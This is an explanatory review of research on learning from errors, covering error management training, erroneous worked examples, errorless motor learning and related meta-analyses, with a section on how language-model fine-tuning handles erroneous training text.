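# When People Learn from Studying Errors, and Whether Language Models Do Too

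## What does it mean to study an error?

Researchers study learning from errors in educational psychology, workplace training and, more recently, machine learning. Those who study people ask whether they learn a skill better when their training includes mistakes than when they see and practise only correct work. Several influential psychologists thought they did not. B. F. Skinner likened errors to punishment, and Albert Bandura wanted guidance that would spare learners the consequences of their mistakes. Since the late 1980s, experimenters have tested whether mistakes do help, in groups including adults learning office software and schoolchildren learning mathematics. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related choice between filtering wrong answers out of the training data and keeping them to use in some way.

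### Own errors and other people's

A pupil may think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Mathematics educators call this whole number thinking. The pupil counts the parts and ignores their size. In an example from the University of Melbourne's *The decimal-fraction link*, 0.621 seems larger than 0.7 because it has 621 parts and 0.7 has only 7. The belief survives partly because it often produces right answers. Asked to compare 0.25 with 0.70, the same pupil correctly picks 0.70, but only because 70 is larger than 25. A class that mostly discusses decimals of equal length therefore leaves the misconception unchallenged, according to Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers*. Figures in Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* show that a pupil with a decimal misconception has between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of showing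 the same one six months or more later.

A teacher could use error management training, which lets the pupil make this error and learn from it. The pupil gets a number-line program, a brief explanation of how it works and an assurance that mistakes are welcome. The pupil puts 0.25 to the right of 0.7, sees the program move it to the left, and has to work out why. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), describes trainers who repeat slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and otherwise don't intervene.

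Alternatively, the teacher could show the pupil somebody else's mistake, for example: "Maya says 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7. Where did she go wrong?" This is called an erroneous example. Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) ran almost exactly this exercise with 208 middle school students in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*. Some students had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's decimal errors, while the rest solved corresponding problems and received feedback.

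Some exercises fall in between. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, analyse an algebra experiment in which one group studied correct solutions and then answered questions about a mistake somebody might make. The decimal pupil would see a page showing that 0.7 is larger, then be asked why it would be wrong to compare 25 with 7. The researchers designed the exercise partly because many teachers are reluctant to show errors to a class.

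There are reasons to expect that people learn differently from their own errors than from someone else's, but this is an empirical question. Zhang and Fiorella's *An integrated model of learning from errors* divides learning from one's own errors into two phases. First, the learner produces a wrong answer, which calls up related knowledge. Then the learner detects and corrects the error, which leads them to explain what went wrong. A pupil who reads about Maya skips the first phase, unless the pupil shares her belief. Keith and Frese considered the difference important enough to exclude studies in which researchers had selected the errors and presented them to the trainees. They do describe one such study of firefighters, in which trainees who read incident stories containing the commander's errors later spotted more problems in new scenarios than trainees who read success stories.

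The most direct test is *Productive versus vicarious failure* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2022). Before a lesson, students either attempted a problem or looked at another student's attempts, and both activities prepared them equally well for the lesson. A single study of one teaching method is not enough to justify merging the two literatures, but it suggests that much of the benefit may remain when the error is someone else's.

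Any claim that errors help must also specify what they are being compared with. Error management research usually compares its training with step-by-step instruction, which steers people away from mistakes, or with free exploration without the encouraging slogans. None of the studies that Keith and Frese pooled had an untrained control group, so their results measure an advantage over other training. Research on erroneous examples compares them with correct worked examples and ordinary problem solving.

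Whether studying errors appears to help can depend on the comparison group. In the algebra experiment that Barbieri and Silla analyse, 206 students in eleven classrooms were randomly assigned to one of four groups: displayed errors, correct examples, correct examples with a question about a potential error, and plain problem solving. On the equation-solving test, the students who had explained displayed errors did better than the problem solvers, but they did not differ reliably from the students who had studied correct examples.

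### Effect sizes and moderators

Studies use different tests, so researchers put their results on a common scale. The effect size, written d, is the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the weighted average of the two groups' variances. A closely related measure, g, shrinks the estimate slightly when samples are small, but the two measures can be interpreted the same way.

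An effect size is easier to picture as a percentile, and *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* (Lipsey et al., 2012) explains how to convert it. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the average member of the comparison group is at that group's 50th percentile. The average trained learner scores d standard deviations higher, where d is the effect size, and a table of the normal curve gives that score's percentile in the comparison group.

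*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) estimates the average benefit of erroneous examples at g = 0.136. Keith and Frese estimate the average benefit of error management training at d = 0.44 overall, and at d = 0.80 on tests of adaptive transfer, where learners had to change a procedure or devise a new one. The table converts these three effect sizes from studies of people into points on an imaginary decimals test, where the comparison group averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 15.

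| Effect size | Average score of the trained group | Percentile of the average trained learner within the comparison group | Chance that a random trained learner outscores a random comparison learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50th | 50% |
| 0.136 | 62 | 55th | 54% |
| 0.44 | 67 | 67th | 62% |
| 0.80 | 72 | 79th | 71% |

Even with the largest of these effects, d = 0.80, a randomly chosen comparison learner scores higher than a randomly chosen trained one almost three times in ten.

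Many papers call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, after the statistician Jacob Cohen, who cautioned against using the labels so generally. Lipsey and colleagues compare the habit to judging a child's height against that of all mammals. School programmes rarely achieve as much as 0.30 on standardised reading and mathematics tests, so by that standard 0.25 is large and 0.136 is modest but not negligible. The standard suits the error management figures less well, because those come mostly from tests that experimenters set after a laboratory course in software. Effect sizes also depend on the sample. Students from a single school vary less than students from a whole country, so the same gain in points yields a bigger effect size in the single school.

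The studies behind the 0.44 average also varied. Some found an advantage of more than a standard deviation, and a few found that error management training did worse than the training it was compared with. One moderator that might help explain the spread is the kind of test. The 0.80 comes from eleven studies of adaptive transfer, whereas the thirteen that tested analogical transfer, on tasks built like the training tasks, averaged 0.20.

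Such a contrast isn't an experiment, because people are randomised to groups within a trial, not to the trials themselves. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, makes this point in its handbook for reviewers. Studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. In Keith and Frese's pool, for example, error management training also had a bigger advantage over step-by-step instruction than over free exploration. If the researchers who set unfamiliar test tasks also tended to choose step-by-step instruction as the comparison, it would be hard to tell which of those choices explained the bigger advantage.

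Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants between siblings. The donor's age might correlate with success across patients, but probably because the recipient's age affects the outcome and siblings tend to be close in age.

A randomised contrast avoids the problem. Every pupil gets the page about Maya, and a coin toss decides who is also asked to write down why she is wrong. Both groups then have the same teacher, test and topic, and only chance determines which pupils are in each. If those who wrote explanations do better by more than chance would produce, the explanations are the likely cause. Some moderators are hard to randomise. An experimenter can't assign prior knowledge at random, for example, without first teaching it. For such moderators, the best available evidence is usually a difference between stronger and weaker pupils within one study, preferably repeated in several.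 Cochrane rates differences within studies as more reliable than differences between them.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text become more probable. Developers do this first on an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and then often on a smaller set of chosen prompts and responses. The latter is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises this quantity, the loss:

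L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and p_θ(yₜ | …) is the probability the model assigns to the token yₜ given everything before it. The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and training averages the loss over all the records. The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the loss, and a token with probability 1 would add nothing.

Suppose the prompt asks which is larger, 0.25 or 0.7, and treat each number as a single token. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "0.7" a probability of 0.9 and "0.25" a probability of 0.1. The first token of the recorded response adds about 0.11 to the loss if it is "0.7" and about 2.3 if it is "0.25". Training pushes up the model's score for the recorded token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is nine times as strong when the recorded answer is wrong. Because the probabilities must sum to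 one, raising the probability of "0.25" also lowers that of the alternatives, mainly "0.7".

The formula has no term for truth, so the loss is calculated the same way for Maya's answer and a mathematician's. Any difference in how training treats them must come from the surrounding text or a different training objective.

### Four things training can do with an error

The simplest use of an error is imitation. The training record contains the question and the response "0.25 is larger, because 25 is larger than 7", and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce that response when given the question. This is like a pupil memorising a misprinted answer key, which isn't studying an error. Models imitate errors this way when mistakes enter their training data unnoticed.

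A developer can add the label "Here is a wrong answer:" before Maya's reasoning in the training record. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of her words, but after the question and the label together rather than after the question alone. The developer hopes the model will learn to distinguish the two contexts and answer correctly when the label is absent or marks the answer as right. The loss does not guarantee this, because the same parameters produce the probabilities in both contexts. Raising the probability of her words in one context can also raise it in the other, and only experiments can show by how much.

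The label's position matters more than a human reader might expect. A pupil who reads "this is wrong" at the bottom of a page can reread the page with that in mind. In next-token training, each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. If the label follows the error, the model is trained to produce the error with no warning before it, and then to produce the label.

Retry data also include the right answer. For example, a response might be: "0.25 is larger, because 25 is larger than 7. No, that is wrong: 0.7 is seven tenths and 0.25 is only two and a half tenths, so 0.7 is larger." Fine-tuning on this text makes a model more likely to correct the error after making it, which is useful if the model sometimes makes such errors, but it also makes the model more likely to make the error in the first place. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, call this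 the obvious danger of training on mistakes. They add that such text is probably rare in ordinary writing, because writers delete the mistakes they notice. In their experiments with artificial school mathematics problems, however, models pretrained on solutions with many inserted and corrected errors still wrote mostly correct steps.

Imitation, labelled imitation and retry data thus all raise the probability of the erroneous text in the context where it appears. Even training on a page where Maya's reasoning is described as wrong teaches the model to write that reasoning, at least after the words that introduce it.

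Developers can avoid this by masking the erroneous tokens, which means leaving them out of the sum in the loss. The tokens remain in the text as context for the correction, but training no longer pushes the model to produce them. Ye and colleagues point out that masking is simple when the whole wrong solution comes before the critique, but much more awkward when errors and corrections alternate within one solution.

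The remaining option is to lower the error's probability directly. The developer might penalise Maya's answer whenever the model produces it, or pair it with a correct answer and use preference optimisation to raise the correct answer's probability relative to Maya's. This comes closest to the everyday idea of learning not to do something. But a penalty alone does not determine which answers gain the probability that "0.25" loses. Some of it could go to "they are equal", which is also wrong.

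The difference between studying one's own errors and studying others' has a rough counterpart in language models. A developer can train a model on wrong answers that people or other models wrote, or on the mistakes it makes when it attempts the question itself. The second approach uses errors the model is prone to, much as the number-line program draws out the pupil's own belief.

### What would count as transfer from people to models?

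In training research, transfer means applying what one has learned to a different task. The pupil learning decimals shows analogical transfer by comparing 0.34 with 0.8 correctly, and perhaps adaptive transfer by finding a number between 0.7 and 0.71, where comparing digits is not enough. Transfer has a different sense when applied to the two literatures, where a finding about people transfers to models if errors also help models under the conditions in which they help people.

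Suppose pupils gain from the page about Maya mainly when they also get an explanation of her mistake. That finding would transfer to language models if they also gained more from explained errors than from unexplained ones.

The same condition could help people and models for different reasons. An explanation might help a pupil by drawing attention to the size of the parts. It might help a model because it contains correct reasoning, which training makes more probable along with everything else in the record. Evidence that a condition helps both can't show whether they share a mechanism, but it is still useful for prediction. Someone who knows that heat speeds up both the drying of paint and the rising of dough can predict both effects without knowing any chemistry.

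Effects in people and models can be compared by direction and rank order, but not by size. The human studies calculate effect sizes by dividing by the spread between learners. Most experiments on models report the percentage of test questions answered correctly, often for only a few trained models, with no comparable measure of spread. A gain of five percentage points in a model therefore can't be compared in size with a g of 0.136.

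Experiments on language models, however, can isolate causes better. A researcher can train two copies of the same model on data that differ only in whether the errors come with an explanation, which is a more controlled comparison than any classroom allows. But a result for one model and one kind of problem may not hold for others.

Maya's page gives the pupil an error, a warning that it is an error and a task to perform on it. No single training record provides all three, so we can use a human finding about erroneous examples to make a prediction about models only after specifying how training uses the error. The prediction for training a model to imitate errors labelled as errors may well differ from the prediction for penalizing them.

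## Do people learn more when they are encouraged to make errors?

Adults learning software usually learn more when they are encouraged to make errors, provided that the test comes after the training and includes tasks they haven't practised. The advantage is small on familiar tasks, and there is probably none during the training. It is less clear that the encouragement causes the advantage. In one later experiment, trainees told to avoid errors but learn from any they made did just as well as those encouraged to make them.

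### What happens in a session

Keith and Frese, in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), taught PowerPoint to 55 education students who had never used it. Each student worked alone in a session of two and a half hours. The session began with a two-page manual, which covered the menus, the toolbars and how to undo a mistake, and a simple practice slide with written instructions. The students thought aloud as they worked so that the researchers could analyse their thoughts later.

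The experimenter then gave the student a printed slide and 15 minutes to reproduce it, then a second slide with a table and another 15 minutes. Students in the comparison group followed written instructions for every step. Students in the error management group had no instructions for the task, only a poster with slogans such as "Errors are a natural part of the learning process!" and an assurance that there is always a way out of an error. The experimenter repeated the slogans aloud but helped only when a student could not go on, for example after closing the file by accident. A third group had the same slogans and, for the second slide, a list of questions to ask themselves, such as "What is my problem?"

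Most of the errors probably came from the difficulty of the tasks and the lack of instructions. During the second slide, students in the two error management groups remarked about 21 times that something had gone wrong, compared with about 9 times in the comparison group. *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* (Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1991 course that went further by including tasks nobody in the pilot tests had managed, such as typing the Danish word "øre" in WordStar, a 1980s word processor. One of the slogans the paper lists is "Look at the screen", because beginners who had made an error tended to look away and miss what had changed.

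For the test, students had 36 minutes to reproduce three harder slides without the manual. Some parts repeated the training with small changes, such as a table with four rows instead of three. Other parts required functions nobody had practised, such as drawing a bar chart. All the groups did about equally well on the familiar parts, but the error management groups did better by 0.75 standard deviations on the unfamiliar ones. The list of questions made no reliable difference.

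That 0.75 depends on a statistical adjustment for computer experience. The students in the comparison group happened to know more relevant computer functions beforehand, and without the adjustment, the difference on the unfamiliar parts is not significant. The adjustment is sensible, but the comparison group had only 18 students, and a chance difference like this can matter a good deal in a group that small.

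### What 24 studies found on average

Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis pools 24 such comparisons, with 2,183 participants. The table gives the average advantage of error management training overall and in each subset of studies. The confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true average.

| Studies | Number of studies | d | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
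| Tested during training | 4 | −0.15 | −0.47 to 0.17 |
| Tested after training | 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Analogical transfer | 13 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Adaptive transfer | 11 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Task gives clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| Task gives unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.49 |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement | 13 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

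(Five studies had both kinds of comparison group, so the last two rows add up to more than 24.)

During training, the people who were exploring did slightly worse, if anything, which is unsurprising since they were working without instructions. A trainer who judged the method by how the class was doing halfway through would therefore probably abandon it.

The row on feedback tests a central idea of the theory, that learners can only use an error if they notice it. A beginner who tries to insert a table with a word processor can see whether it worked, but a statistics program may print pages of output that a beginner can't interpret. The averages differ in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08, meaning that a gap this large would turn up by chance about eight times in a hundred if clarity made no difference). The two people who classified the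 studies also agreed less about clarity than about anything else. Keith and Frese suggest that clear feedback might simply help every kind of training.

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of encouragement, because both groups explored without guidance and only one was told that errors were welcome. The advantage of 0.19 is small and uncertain. Keith and Frese used one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided test, p would be about .09 for this result and about .07 for the 0.20 on analogical transfer, so neither would be statistically significant.

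### Reasons for caution about the average

One strength of the 24 studies is that all but one randomised people to their training. Another is that eleven were unpublished. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, so an average of published studies alone might well be too high.

The 24 studies covered a much narrower range of skills than the term "error management training" suggests. Eighteen taught people to use software, three taught them to search electronic databases, and three used computer simulations of decision-making. Most participants were university students, and none of the researchers measured how people later performed at work.

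When a study included test tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, because the theory is mainly about hard tasks. This choice favours the method. Heimbeck and colleagues, for example, found no difference between their groups on easy tasks, and the average excludes that result. The 0.44 therefore isn't an estimate of the benefit on a typical task.

Michael Frese, who developed the method with colleagues, co-wrote six of the 24 studies. The method's advantage was at least 0.69 in all six, with a simple average of 0.86, compared with 0.41 in the other eighteen. Something other than bias may explain the gap. Five of the six included a comparison with step-by-step instruction, against which the method does best, and trainers who know a method well may run it better. Still, the lower figure is probably a better guide to what to expect from an ordinary trainer.

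### Two studies that found the opposite

Debowski, Wood and Bandura (2001) taught 48 people to search an electronic database. Those guided by a trainer did about 0.75 standard deviations better than those given error management training. This result supports Bandura, who had long argued for guidance.

Keith and Frese attribute the result to unclear feedback. Almost any database search returns some records, and a beginner can't easily tell whether they are the right ones. The guided trainees had somebody to correct them immediately. But unclear feedback can't be the full explanation, because Wood and colleagues (2000) also taught database searching and found an advantage of 0.69 for error management training over exploring without guidance. Together, the two results plausibly mean that people can learn something about searching from their errors, but learn more from a good trainer when the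 search results give them so little feedback. Both studies were small, so the difference between their results could also be partly due to chance.

The other exception is an experiment by Gully and colleagues (2002), in which 181 people learned to track and classify targets on a simulated radar screen. Trainees told to avoid errors scored half a standard deviation higher than those encouraged to make them. Lyons (2014), in *Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes*, notes that the score came from the last practice trial. People who are still following advice to make errors can be expected to make some. Lyons also points out that simulations like this leave little time to think about a mistake, because the targets keep moving. The effect also varied with the trainees' ability, which a later section discusses.

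The meta-analysis records these results as −0.73 and −0.44, after correcting for small samples and averaging Gully's two comparison groups. Both must be among the thirteen studies of analogical transfer, because the effects in the eleven adaptive studies are too similar to one another to include either. Without these two results, the analogical average would rise from 0.20 to roughly a third of a standard deviation, based on the published effect sizes and standard errors. That is still well below the adaptive average of 0.80, but some of the original gap may be due to guidance and the timing of the test rather than to how unfamiliar the tasks were.

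### Is it the errors or the encouragement?

Heimbeck and colleagues tested the slogans by teaching Excel to 87 students in three groups of 29. One group explored with the slogans, one explored without them, and one followed step-by-step instructions while the experimenter immediately corrected any mistake. Everyone took a test right after the 45-minute training and a harder one a week later.

The group with the slogans did best on both occasions. On the most difficult tasks in the later test, its members completed an average of 3.5 steps, compared with 2.1 for those who explored without slogans and 1.6 for those who followed instructions. The last two groups did not differ reliably on this or any other reported measure. For beginners with 45 minutes to learn a spreadsheet, making errors without the slogans was apparently not enough to improve learning.

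However, the slogans combine two pieces of advice, to make errors and to learn from them. Lyons separated the two. In the first of two experiments, 121 people learned to choose repairs for a damaged spacesuit on Mars, weighing the astronaut's safety against cost, supplies and delays. Some were told to make errors and learn from them. Others were told to try to avoid errors, but to learn from any that occurred. The rest read an expert's notes, which led them to the right decision in every practice case.

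The final test presented four new kinds of damage at once, with limited supplies for dealing with them. Out of 60 points, the people encouraged to make errors averaged 31.9, those advised to avoid errors but learn from them averaged 33.5, and those who had read the expert's notes averaged 26.0. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two averages. The experiment is evidence for letting people work out answers and learn from the ones they get wrong, but not for telling them that errors are desirable.

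Lyons's second experiment, with 140 students, used a manual skill adapted from surgical stitching. Participants used a curved needle to close straight slits in foam insulation, and then had to close a curved slit. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though the participants who had followed instructions while an experimenter watched were the most accurate on average.

In an experiment that Lyons summarises, Carter and Beier (2010) taught working-age adults to use the database program Microsoft Access. One group heard the slogans but also had step-by-step instructions, so they had few errors to learn from. They still did better than people who had only the instructions, and a week later they did as well as people who had full error management training. If the slogans help even people who make few errors, they may work partly by changing how people approach the test. Somebody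 who has heard for an hour that errors are normal might be less inclined to give up after their first error.

### Staying calm and checking one's work

Keith and Frese designed their PowerPoint experiment to find out why the method works. They proposed two mechanisms, emotion control and metacognition. Emotion control means keeping frustration and worry from taking attention away from the task. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which here includes planning, monitoring and evaluating progress. A student following instructions gets little practice at either, but needs both in a test without instructions.

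Two raters who didn't know which group each student was in measured metacognition by classifying each remark from the recordings, and a questionnaire measured emotion control. The researchers then checked whether the training was associated with higher scores on each measure, whether higher scores were associated with better adaptive transfer, and whether the training still made a difference among students with similar scores. After accounting for both measures, the estimated effect of the training on adaptive transfer fell to about zero.

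This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. The students filled in the emotion questionnaire after the test, so those who had struggled may have inferred that they had been flustered, as Keith and Frese acknowledge. The measure of metacognition avoids this problem, but nobody randomly assigned students to be more or less reflective. The closest test was the group given the list of questions. These students asked themselves many more questions of that kind but did not score reliably higher, perhaps because half an hour of practice was too short for the questions to help. Later researchers have also had trouble reproducing the result. Lyons reports that Carter and Beier did not find that either mechanism explained the benefit, and neither did Lyons in the spacesuit experiment.

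If people benefit from making errors because they learn to stay calm, that gives no reason to expect errors to help a language model, since the loss that fine-tuning minimises has no term for frustration. Learning to check and revise has a closer parallel in training a model on retry data.

### Drivers, employees and teams

Ivancic and Hesketh (2000) tested the method in a driving simulator. Half of their 44 learners drove a course designed to cause errors, while the others drove a straight road without obstacles. Afterward, those who had made errors made fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but they were also less confident. In a second experiment, the learners only watched videos of another driver either handling a situation correctly or crashing. Lyons reports that those who saw the crashes were better at avoiding the same mistakes, but no better in new situations.

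This seems to conflict with Hartmann and colleagues' finding that students who looked at another student's failed attempts were as well prepared for a lesson as students who made their own. One's own errors may matter more for a skill like driving than for a mathematics lesson. But the two driving experiments differed in more than whose errors people saw. Nobody in the video experiment practised driving, and in the simulator experiment the learners on the straight road missed out on difficult situations as well as errors.

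Six of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis recruited employees, and one comes fairly close to ordinary workplace training. Heimbeck and colleagues describe how Irmer, Pfeffer and Frese (1991) built a day of error management training into a three-day course at a software school. Participants did better than those who took the usual three-day course, and the same experienced teacher taught the conventional part of both. Few employers would want to replace all instruction with exploration, so this mixed course is probably more relevant to them than the laboratory version.

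In *Team Error Management Training*, Gray (2019) tried the method on 97 teams of three students, who flew a simulated spaceship. All the teams learned their roles from videos and flew two practice missions. About half also saw posters and heard repeatedly that errors and inefficiencies are useful information. In a harder third mission, these teams used their weapons more efficiently than the others. Their members also felt safer raising problems with one another and believed they had learned more from errors.

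Gray expected encouragement to make the teams talk more about errors, but the recordings showed no significant increase. A simpler explanation for the gain in efficiency is that the trainer had told the encouraged teams to care about inefficiencies, so they may have tried harder not to waste ammunition.

### Guesses, confident mistakes and problems before lessons

Memory researchers have instead asked whether people's own wrong guesses interfere with learning the right answer. Skinner and Bandura would have expected them to. *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that mostly suggest otherwise. People usually remember a correct answer better if they first give a wrong one and are then told the correct answer. Without that feedback, they rarely answer correctly on a second test.

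Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that, after feedback, people are more likely to correct a wrong answer they had been confident in than one they had guessed. They called this hypercorrection. A common explanation is that being wrong surprises people when they felt sure, so they pay more attention to the correction.

Most of these experiments concern single facts, so they may not be good evidence that the pupil who is certain that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 will quickly learn that it isn't. The pupil's belief produces wrong answers to a whole class of questions, and the Melbourne figures on how long such beliefs last suggest that correcting one answer often leaves the belief in place.

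Productive failure applies a similar idea to whole lessons. Pupils try to solve a problem before being taught how, usually fail, and then have the lesson. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, estimate that this order has an average advantage of g = 0.36 over having the lesson first.

Critics who draw on cognitive load theory, which emphasises the limits of working memory, doubt that beginners should be encouraged to make errors. They argue that searching for an unknown method uses up attention that pupils need for learning it. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2020), primary school pupils learned about energy efficiency, and those who had the explanation before trying problems did better on similar ones. The order may matter less than whether pupils get help at some point. Metcalfe and colleagues cite two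 meta-analyses by Alfieri and colleagues (2011), in which discovery learning without assistance had limited success, but discovery combined with feedback, worked examples or requests for explanations did better than explicit instruction.

Metcalfe and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with about 175 pupils at a New York school who were preparing for the state algebra examination, which they had to pass to graduate from high school. Teachers taught one part of the syllabus in eight ordinary sessions. For the other part, the pupils took four short tests, and after each one the teacher spent a session on the class's errors. The teachers swapped topics in the second year, so that neither method had the easier material.

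Pupils gained 12.7 percentage points from the ordinary teaching and 10.6 from the teaching based on errors, but the difference was not significant. The researchers emphasise the gain per hour of teaching, which was 3.5 points with errors and 2.1 without, because tests took up half of the error-based sessions and left teachers only half as long to teach. This could help a school that is short of teachers. But pupils spent the same amount of time in class either way, and some of the gain in the error-based sessions may have come from taking the tests, which is known to strengthen memory. The results also depended on the teacher. One teacher's pupils gained much more per hour of teaching with errors than without, while another's gained about the same from both.

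### The case for avoiding errors

Some researchers have developed the opposite method, errorless learning, in which the trainer arranges practice so that the learner hardly ever fails. A beginner at golf might start by putting from close to the hole and gradually move back. The theory is that people who keep missing try out conscious rules about their movements, which burdens working memory and makes the skill less automatic. Learners who rarely miss have less reason to do this, so they should be better able to perform the skill while thinking about something else.

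*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 experiments with 1,509 participants, on skills that included dart throwing, rugby passing and walking after a stroke. In the fourteen experiments whose success rates could be pooled, errorless practice had an average advantage of g = 0.506. Results varied so much between experiments that the confidence interval runs from −0.308 to 1.319, so the true average could be anything from a modest harm to a large benefit.

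For accuracy, such as the distance from a target, the average advantage was 0.854 across eight studies. It fell to 0.358 when Wong and colleagues left out two studies with a high risk of bias. The smaller advantage was still statistically significant, and the other six studies agreed well with one another. The researchers rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low throughout.

These results don't directly contradict the findings on error management training. Wong and colleagues left out tests of transfer, where error management training has its largest advantage. Their comparison groups practised in conditions that allowed errors, which is not the same as being told that errors are useful and having time to work out what went wrong. These groups resemble the students in Heimbeck and colleagues' study who explored without slogans and did no better than the group that followed instructions.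 A golfer who misses also learns less from the error than a software user might, because the ball's position shows that the stroke was wrong but not which part of the movement to change.

The evidence for errorless practice is most consistent for people with impairments. In four studies of success rates, whose participants included children with intellectual disabilities and adults learning to fit an artificial leg, the average advantage was 0.804, and results varied little between studies. Heimbeck and colleagues, who favour learning from errors for most adults, accept that people with severe memory problems may do better without making errors. The usual explanation is that such people may retain a wrong response without remembering that it was wrong, so making an error gives them practice at repeating it. Of the human cases, this one most resembles a language model that imitates unmarked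 errors in its training data.

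## Do worked examples with errors beat correct ones?

Worked examples with errors probably don't beat correct ones in general. They have a small average advantage over a mixture of correct examples and ordinary problem solving. Their best-replicated advantage is over problem solving, but experiments that compare them directly with correct examples have had mixed results, and some found no reliable difference.

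### What the pupil does with the error

Barbieri and Silla describe an exercise in which a fictional pupil, Himanshu, solves x² + 8x − 48 = 0 by factoring. He needs two numbers that multiply to −48 and add up to 8. The right ones are 12 and −4. In the erroneous example, he picks 24 and −2, which have the right product but add up to 22. Pupils read that these factors are wrong, explain in writing why Himanshu can't use them, and then solve a similar equation. The four worksheets contained twelve such pairs of example and practice problem.

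Pupils given correct examples saw Himanshu use 12 and −4 and had to explain why he chose them. A good answer to either question mentions that the factors must add up to 8, so the two exercises teach much the same thing. This probably limits how far their results can differ.

Computer versions often have the learner do more. Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting Misconceptions*, built a program that teaches fraction arithmetic. One of its errors is 1/4 + 1/8 = 2/8, from adding the numerators and keeping the larger denominator. The learner picks out a fictional character's mistake from three options, solves the same problem correctly and then gives the character advice for next time. The program colours right entries green and wrong ones red, offers hints, and moves to the next problem only when everything is correct. The design follows guidelines from Adams and colleagues,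 who recommend a fictional student to avoid embarrassing a real one.

Several theories try to explain why this might work better than studying a correct solution. A pupil who shares Himanshu's misconception has to confront it. Barbieri and Silla also mention negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what doesn't work, which may make pupils more certain of the method that does. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes cascade theory, the idea that people learn by getting stuck, reflecting and repairing their knowledge. An error may be more likely than a correct solution to get them stuck.

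Erroneous examples are demanding. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues point out that the learner has to keep the correct steps in mind while finding, explaining and fixing the wrong one. Someone who doesn't yet know the correct steps may have little attention left for learning them.

### Two averages with different comparisons

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research*, by Ecenaz Alemdag, Anja Eichelmann and Susanne Narciss, is the most direct attempt to measure the average benefit of studying erroneous examples. Across 177 effect sizes from 42 papers, the benefit over studying correct examples or solving problems was statistically significant but small (g = 0.136).

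An earlier meta-analysis is more favourable to correct examples. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of learners from primary school to university. Worked examples of all kinds had an average advantage of g = 0.48 over more standard practices such as solving problems. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that used incorrect ones, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. Examples had a medium-sized benefit both for learning a skill and for practising it.

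The figures 0.48 and 0.136 measure advantages over different things, so they don't conflict. But we can't tell from 0.136 whether erroneous examples beat correct ones. Suppose that half of the comparisons behind it were with correct examples and half with problem solving, and that correct examples were 0.48 better than problem solving in those studies too. If erroneous examples were 0.376 better than problem solving, they would be 0.104 worse than correct examples, and their average advantage would still be 0.136. The even split is invented, but it shows that erroneous examples can have a positive average advantage over a mixed comparison group even when correct examples are better.

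The mathematics review's finding about correct and incorrect examples is also fairly weak evidence, because it compares different studies and few of them used errors. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version in *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. It covered 49 studies from 40 articles, only seven of which included incorrect examples, and the type of example made no significant difference. The individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. With so much variation and so few articles on errors, adding or removing a handful of studies could easily change the result.

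In *Conditions for effective learning from erroneous examples*, Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) systematically reviewed 40 studies in fields including mathematics, medicine and science. They concluded that erroneous examples can help people learn both what to do and what to avoid, according to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle. The benefit depends strongly on the prompts and feedback that come with the error, the complexity of the task and what the learner already knows. This is consistent with a benefit that is small on average but larger under some conditions. The review isn't fully independent support for the meta-analysis, though, because two reviews of the same topic in the same year probably share many studies.

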